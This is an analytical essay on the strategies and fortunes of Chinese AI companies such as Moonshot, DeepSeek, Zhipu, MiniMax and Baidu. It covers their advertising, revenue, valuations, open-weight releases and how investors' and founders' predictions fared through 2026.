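In February 2024 Yang told Zhang that chip supply had improved and would not be a major bottleneck for the next year or two. Five months later Liang said chips were his main problem. The Overseas Unicorn interviewers estimated that OpenAI had at least 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a newer model than High-Flyer's A100s. Yang had a better answer by November, when he said that training budgets might have become unsustainable if they had kept rising from $1 billion to $10 billion and then $100 billion. Reinforcement learning, he said, started from a lower base, which gave companies with less money but good ideas a better chance.

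Rivals with more users were a particular problem for Yang because his flywheel depended on having many users. Kimi competed well at first. In March 2024 it had at least 2.25 million daily users across all platforms, close to the 2.33 million of Baidu's Ernie Bot, according to AI New Intelligence's *After Kimi Became Popular, Other Major Models in China Feel the Pressure*. That September, Kimi's mobile app had almost 7 million daily users and ByteDance's Doubao had about 3 million, according to the broker Huajin Securities. But people had downloaded Doubao more than 120 million times and Kimi about 43 million, and by October Doubao had far more monthly mobile users.

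Yang replied that big companies had other priorities and that it was hard to create a new kind of organisation inside an old culture. Liang also thought their profitable older businesses were a burden. These disadvantages may help a start-up invent something first, but ByteDance could still copy the invention and offer it to its existing users.

Yang said that even a six-month lead over imitators was valuable, depending on what a company did with it. He had chosen long context when he founded Moonshot, before it became fashionable, and thought that companies that waited for a trend would always be followers. Liang conceded that technology had no permanent secrets, but said that copying took time and money, and that his real protection was a team able to produce the next idea. Since neither could promise a lasting lead from one invention, both would have to keep inventing, which is much harder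 for a company that depends on investors' patience.

### Kimi's advertising

Moonshot's spending in 2024 was hard to reconcile with Yang's argument. *Chinese AI firms are splurging on ads* (Jiang) reports that the company spent about 150 million yuan ($21 million) on advertising in the third quarter, second only to ByteDance's 200 million among Chinese AI companies. These figures are estimates by the marketing analysts AppGrowing, who offered them only for reference. *Moonshot AI Halts Advertising Campaigns Amid DeepSeek Craze* (zhangxinyue, 2025) gives 199 million yuan for October alone, which put Kimi 16th among all apps in China. Kimi had no paid plan.

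TMTPost reported that Moonshot at first paid 12 or 13 yuan to acquire each new user, and later at least 30 yuan on the video site Bilibili. According to Huajin Securities, a little over 27% of Kimi's new users came back on the third day. At 30 yuan per new user, Moonshot would have paid about 110 yuan for each one who came back.

That November, Yang told reporters that Kimi had 36 million monthly users and that his main task was now to improve retention. He said some marketing was necessary, but retention depended closely on how good the technology was. If he was right, Moonshot might have helped Kimi more by spending its marketing money on the model.

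Yang had said that user feedback on one generation of language models was of little use to the next. This weakened the flywheel argument for buying users, which depends on their feedback improving the next model. Sacra estimates that Moonshot spent roughly $100 million on advertising in 2024, more than Yang thought GPT-4 had cost to train. The company suspended the campaigns in February 2025.

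## How both positions fared after DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights and cheap paid access. Both sides could cite it as support. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had set out to research AGI and leave products to others, so R1 supported Yang's priorities. R1 also gave application companies a strong model that they did not have to train, and by March Zhu was telling founders to build on DeepSeek's models.

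Each claim is incomplete. DeepSeek could do research without customers because a trading fund paid for it, and Moonshot had no such fund. The application companies got R1 only because Liang had not followed the advice to leave training to others. Without laboratories like his, they would have had to build on Meta's Llama or pay for a closed model.

### Who should train models

Moonshot had spent heavily in 2024 to win users for its chatbot, but it suspended the advertising a month after R1 appeared. In July 2025 it released Kimi K2 with open weights, although Yang had once said that a company that gave away a large model had probably fallen behind. It released K2.5 in January 2026, K2.6 in April and K3 in July. Developers became its main customers. By June 2026, more than 70% of its revenue came from its API, which lets other companies' software use its models, according to 钛媒体's *Kimi估值升至315亿美元，ARR突破3亿美元*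 (2026).

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. Moonshot explains in *Kimi K3: Open Frontier Intelligence* (2026) that the model contains 896 sub-networks, called experts, and uses 16 of them at a time, which reduces the computation for each token. All 896 still have to be held in memory. Even at half a byte per parameter they would take up 1.4 terabytes, so few application companies can run K3 on their own machines, and most will pay another company to run it for them.

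Moonshot admitted that K3 trailed the best closed models of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. DoNews later wrote that K3 had overtaken the closed flagships across the board, contradicting Moonshot's account.

In October 2026 Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3. *Moonshot AI launches new flagship Kim K3.1 Pro model with 3T parameters* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and slightly behind Claude Opus 5.5. On BenchCAD, a test of writing code for 3D models, it came within four percentage points of both. It did much worse on cybersecurity, because Moonshot had removed cybersecurity material from the later training for safety reasons.

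Yang was therefore right that a start-up could stay close to the leaders. But the small gap in coding also weakens his warning to application companies, because a company that builds on open models can get nearly the same coding ability as a leading closed model without paying to train one. That favours Li's picture of many applications built on a few models, as long as someone keeps training those models.

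Li himself had become less sure that anyone could choose those few in advance. "Innovation can't be planned," he said in Dubai in February 2025, adding that companies had to keep investing while the technology was changing so fast (Lim, 2025, *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up*). His remark resembles the main objection to his 2023 complaint. A planner who had cut China's laboratories to a handful that year might well have left out DeepSeek, which was new and had no products.

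By April, Robin Li was again emphasizing applications. He told developers in Wuhan that models and chips were essentially meaningless without them, according to TMTPost's *Without Applications, AI Models and Chips Like DeepSeek are Essentially Meaningless* (2025). He said that more than 100 model launches and updates in two quarters had left developers afraid that their products would soon be obsolete, much as Yang had warned. At the same event, Baidu launched two more models and priced one, Ernie X1 Turbo, at a quarter of DeepSeek's price for R1.

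Baidu also gave up its opposition to open weights. In July 2024 Li had called open-source models an "intellectual tax". On 30 June 2025 Baidu released its Ernie 4.5 models for anyone to download.

Baidu then reorganised its research, as 王 (2026) describes in *李彦宏坐镇，年轻人冲锋，老将离场*. In November 2025 it set up one department for foundation models and another for models built for applications, both reporting to Li. In July 2026 Sun Tianxiang, a 29-year-old with a doctorate from Fudan University, joined Baidu and took over the foundation-model department. People close to the company told 王 that Baidu had concentrated too much on technology and been slow to make money from it.

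On 12 November 2026 Li promised that Baidu would both keep developing frontier foundation models and adapt models to particular applications, according to 赵 (2026), in *百度发布两款应用模型，李彦宏：会持续研发基础大模型*. One of the adapted models began in Baidu's search engine, which has to answer a huge number of requests quickly. The model's designers cut its running cost by compressing its stored record of earlier text. The demands of search give Baidu a better reason to train models than the one Li gave in 2023, since a general model may be too slow or expensive for search. That reason would rarely apply to a start-up, which has far fewer requests over which to spread the cost of training.

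### Where the profits went

The companies' income figures are hard to compare. 晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* (2026) points out that annual recurring revenue (ARR) sometimes covers only repeat income such as subscriptions, and sometimes all recent income projected over a year, including one-off projects. Zhipu and MiniMax have not made clear which definition they use. The table also gives actual revenue where a figure exists, with approximate dollar conversions.

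| Company | Valuation | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | $50 billion before new money (funding round, September 2026) | ARR above $1 billion (August 2026) |
| DeepSeek | 400 billion yuan, or $59 billion (funding round, June 2026) | Revenue of 475 million yuan, or $71 million (January–July 2026) |
| Zhipu | HK$360 billion, or $46 billion (stock market, September 2026) | ARR of $1.6 billion (August 2026); revenue of 954 million yuan, or $142 million (January–June 2026) |
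| MiniMax | HK$100 billion, or $13 billion (stock market, September 2026) | ARR above $800 million (August 2026); revenue of $117 million (January–June 2026) |
| ByteDance's model business | No separate valuation | ARR of $4 billion (press reports, July 2026) |
| Baidu | HK$190 billion, or $24 billion (stock market, 17 November 2026) | Core AI revenue of 13.2 billion yuan, or $2 billion (July–September 2026) |

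ByteDance earned the most from models, if press reports are right. Its $4 billion in July exceeded the combined August figures for Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax, which were about $3.4 billion. ByteDance both trains its own models and owns Doubao, China's most popular chatbot, so its success doesn't fully support either camp.

Zhipu's first-half revenue works out to about $284 million a year, but its August ARR was more than five times that. Either its sales jumped over the summer or the ARR includes income that will not recur.

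Moonshot's ARR passed $100 million in early March and $300 million in mid-June. The company told investors it had passed $1 billion in August and aimed for $2 billion by year-end, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by 杨 (2026) in *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入*. Its valuation rose from $4.3 billion at the end of 2025 to $35 billion in July, when it raised $3.5 billion. The July figures come from ChinaTechNews's *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars. Moonshot then sought more money at a $50 billion valuation and filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing, which Kitson (2026), in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*, expected in the first quarter of 2027.

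#### Paper gains and operating profit

These valuations have given early investors large paper gains. An estimate quoted by DoNews put Meituan's return on one of its investments in Zhipu at 428%, based on the closing price on 4 September 2026. The same estimate put Alibaba's unrealised gains on that year's listings of chip, AI and robot companies at about 168.7 billion yuan ($25 billion).

Zhipu's share price did fall. *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* (Dina, 2026) put the company's market value at $80 billion in early June. In July, K3's debut set off a sell-off in technology shares. *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (China Money Network, 2026) put Zhipu's value at $66 billion by early September, and DoNews gave the equivalent of $46 billion later that month. The three reports may not count the same classes of shares, and K3 was probably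 only one cause of the fall, but new models from rivals threaten a model company's share price.

Operating profit is much scarcer. Anthropic was the only foundation-model company worldwide that DoNews knew to be profitable from public reports. In July, Dina's *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* described open-weight AI as a loss-making business.

One reason is the cost of serving customers. Conventional software companies can add a subscriber for almost nothing, but every request to a model uses computing power. The technology had created the demand that Yang had predicted, but Moonshot could not meet it. On 19 July, two days after launching K3, the company stopped accepting new users, as 钛媒体 reports in *ARR 3亿美元的Kimi，为什么还在追着投资人要钱？* (2026). It kept its chips for existing paying users.

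Zhu told Rao that selling access to models was a dangerous business, because a rival with an equally good model at 5% or 10% of the price could take all the customers overnight. He expected long-run gross margins of 10–20%, like those of a water or electricity company. At a 20% margin, Moonshot would need annual sales of $12.5 billion to earn a gross profit equal to 5% of its $50 billion valuation. That is about 12 times its August ARR, and Moonshot would still have to pay for research out of the gross profit.

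However, prices had not collapsed by September. Zhu himself said that a shortage of computing power had forced Zhipu and DeepSeek to raise theirs. Such a shortage limits how many customers a cheaper rival can take.

Moonshot has also found a way to charge for K3, even though anyone can download it. Under the licence, a company that earns more than $20 million in 12 months from hosting the model must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. Reuters reported that Moonshot was in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over a 30% share of revenue, and Amazon began to offer K3 on 18 September, according to 光锥智能's *AI变天，Kimi怎么补齐"月之暗面"？* (2026). Customers were already asking for a cheaper model, and that month Moonshot released K2.8 Preview, which came close to K3 in ability at half the price.

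#### Users

According to 李, the research firm QuestMobile counted 419 million monthly users for Doubao in September 2026, 158 million for Alibaba's Qwen and 123 million for DeepSeek. Users opened Doubao an average of 72 times a month and DeepSeek 66 times, but opened Qwen and Baidu's Ernie fewer than 20 times each.

In June, Kimi had 7.29 million users by the same firm's count, and Ernie was not in the top ten. Kimi's mobile app had 16.5 million users in October 2024, according to an earlier count. The two counts may use different methods, but Kimi's audience seems to have shrunk by more than half while the company's value multiplied. This fits poorly with both Yang's old plan, in which a growing number of users would improve the model, and Zhu's belief that a model company without users or data of its own has little value.

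DeepSeek is an even odder case because Liang never made consumers his main purpose, yet his chatbot had about 18 times as many users as Kimi in June. DeepSeek earned little from them. If revenue continued at the rate of the first seven months of 2026, it would total about 814 million yuan for the year, and investors had valued the company at nearly 500 times that amount.

#### Baidu's results

In the third quarter of 2026, Baidu's core AI business supplied 53% of the revenue from its main operations, which exclude its video service iQiyi. Its shares fell to a record low of HK$69.7 the day after it published the results, according to 快马财媒's *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026). The company was worth more than $120 billion at its peak in 2021.

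Revenue from AI cloud infrastructure rose 94% in a year, while the applications at the top of Li's inverted pyramid earned 2.6 billion yuan, the same as a year before. Revenue from AI-based marketing fell 15%.

The new revenue was also less profitable than the old. Search advertising, which 快马财媒 says had gross margins above 70%, fell 22% to 11.9 billion yuan. Renting out computing power means buying chips and paying for electricity, and Baidu's overall gross margin dropped from 41.2% to 35.4%. The company still made an adjusted operating profit of 1.71 billion yuan, according to 凤凰网科技's *百度第三季度营收308.1亿元 核心AI新业务收入132亿元* (2026).

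Part of the damage came from a successful application, because people have less reason to click on the advertisements below when Baidu's search engine answers their question directly. Baidu said it was putting users' experience ahead of short-term income, though it also blamed competitors and a weak economy. Its main app lost about 104 million monthly users in a year, as 中国商报 reports in *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026).

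Investors seem to value Baidu's chips more than its software. In August JPMorgan estimated that Baidu's stake in its chip subsidiary Kunlunxin was worth $27–34 billion (宋, 2026, *AI收入连续两季占比过半*). By mid-November the stock market valued all of Baidu at about $24 billion.

### Whether AGI is close enough to plan for

Yang's forecast of "some degree of AGI" within three years runs to February 2027, and by his loose definition he will probably be right. Moonshot says an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the low-level code that runs on its chips. That work used to take skilled engineers.

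In 2026, developers paid Moonshot for a model that was better at coding and long tasks than its last one, so the company's income did not depend on AGI in either Yang's sense or DeepSeek's stricter one. Yang's plan to put better models first could therefore succeed commercially even if AGI were decades away, as long as each improvement brought in enough customers to fund the next.

Zhu came closest to Yang's view in early 2025, when he said that DeepSeek had almost made him believe in AGI. That March he said he would certainly invest if DeepSeek raised money, whatever the price. In June 2026 DeepSeek raised 51 billion yuan from Tencent, the battery-maker CATL, JD.com, NetEase and others. Zhu's fund, GSR, did not take part, and he said the valuation was beyond its range. GSR had once paid 600,000 yuan for 0.3% of a robot start-up. The same share of DeepSeek would have cost 1.2 billion yuan,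 so Zhu's opinion of AGI had little bearing on whether GSR invested.

#### "The last year" of foundation models

In September 2026 Zhu told Rao that this might be the last year of the foundation-model story and that the industry would need a new one in 2027. According to DoNews's summary, he expected stock-market investors to lose interest once Anthropic and the Chinese model companies had listed. This is a forecast about investors, and laboratories could go on training better models for years even if it proved correct.

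He expected applications to take off in 2027, because models could now do real work and those that were good enough had become much cheaper. He also thought models were becoming more alike. He said an American laboratory might spend $500 million to $1 billion on training a new model, and a Chinese laboratory could catch up in two months for 1% of that.

One per cent would be $5–10 million, and Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in July alone. Some of that money pays for serving customers, but Moonshot would hardly need that much if it could keep up so cheaply. Zhu may be counting only the final training run and leaving out failed experiments, staff and chips.

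That autumn there was little evidence for a take-off in 2027. Baidu's application revenue was flat, and Song reports that most users of AI office products were still on free trials. On 17 November Li told business leaders at an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that applications had spread more slowly than he expected, according to *李彦宏：企业要为AI重塑组织架构* (关, 2026). His test for a bubble was whether most companies that used AI increased their profits. He noted that token use was growing fast, but partly because employers were buying allowances for their staff, which is weak evidence that the staff use them profitably.

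Zhu was more hopeful about office agents and named Tencent's WorkBuddy as the leader. His interview appeared on Tencent News and GSR uses the product, so his assessment is not fully independent. He also thought a start-up in this market would have to choose one of three big companies' platforms and work for it. If he is right, applications could boom in 2027 without much benefit to the founders he had been advising since 2023.

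#### "Where did Zhu Xiaohu go wrong?"

Eight days after the interview, DoNews argued in 朱啸虎错在哪儿？ ("Where Did Zhu Xiaohu Go Wrong?") that Zhu's method had worked for mobile apps because he could test demand with a little money and add more later. A foundation model needs years of research before anyone can tell who will pay for it, and by the time demand is clear, the shares are expensive. DeepSeek and humanoid robots had both followed this pattern. GSR began selling its stakes in humanoid robot companies by early 2025 because it could not find real customers for the robots, but valuations kept rising.

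Zhu had answered some of this in the interview. He admitted he had left robotics too early, but still thought the companies were overpriced, and said it was unrealistic to catch every opportunity. DoNews accepted that his questions about revenue were reasonable and that model companies were still slow to make money. It concluded that he had been wrong about the investment returns, whatever happened to the businesses later.

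That is fair for Zhipu and MiniMax. Zhu had stayed away because he could see no exit, and their investors got one. But DoNews focuses mostly on the winners. A fund that had backed all six "little dragons" would also own shares in Baichuan and 01.AI, and the article gives no returns for either. A better grasp of the technology would not have been enough, either. DoNews notes that Lu Qi, an investor who knew far more about AI than Zhu and had spent years explaining large models to founders, was also not among the six companies' early backers.

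Zhu's main predictions stood as follows in November 2026.

| Prediction | Made | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups should forget about raising money for two or three years (a headline's version of his remarks) | March 2023 | Failed: Moonshot alone had raised more than $1 billion within a year |
| No independent large-model company will exist in five years | 2024 | Not yet due (2029); two had listed by 2026 |
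| The best outcome for the six "little dragons" is a sale to a big company | 2024 | Failed: Zhipu and MiniMax listed instead |
| Investors will start to judge AI companies by their returns in 2026 | Early 2026 | Borne out for Baidu, but not for Moonshot, valued at about 50 times its ARR |
| No AI bubble for at least three years | Before September 2026 | Not yet due |
| 2026 may be the last year of the foundation-model story | September 2026 | Not yet due |
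| Applications will take off in 2027 | September 2026 | Not yet due |
| Selling access to models will earn gross margins of 10–20% | September 2026 | Not yet due; he gave no date |
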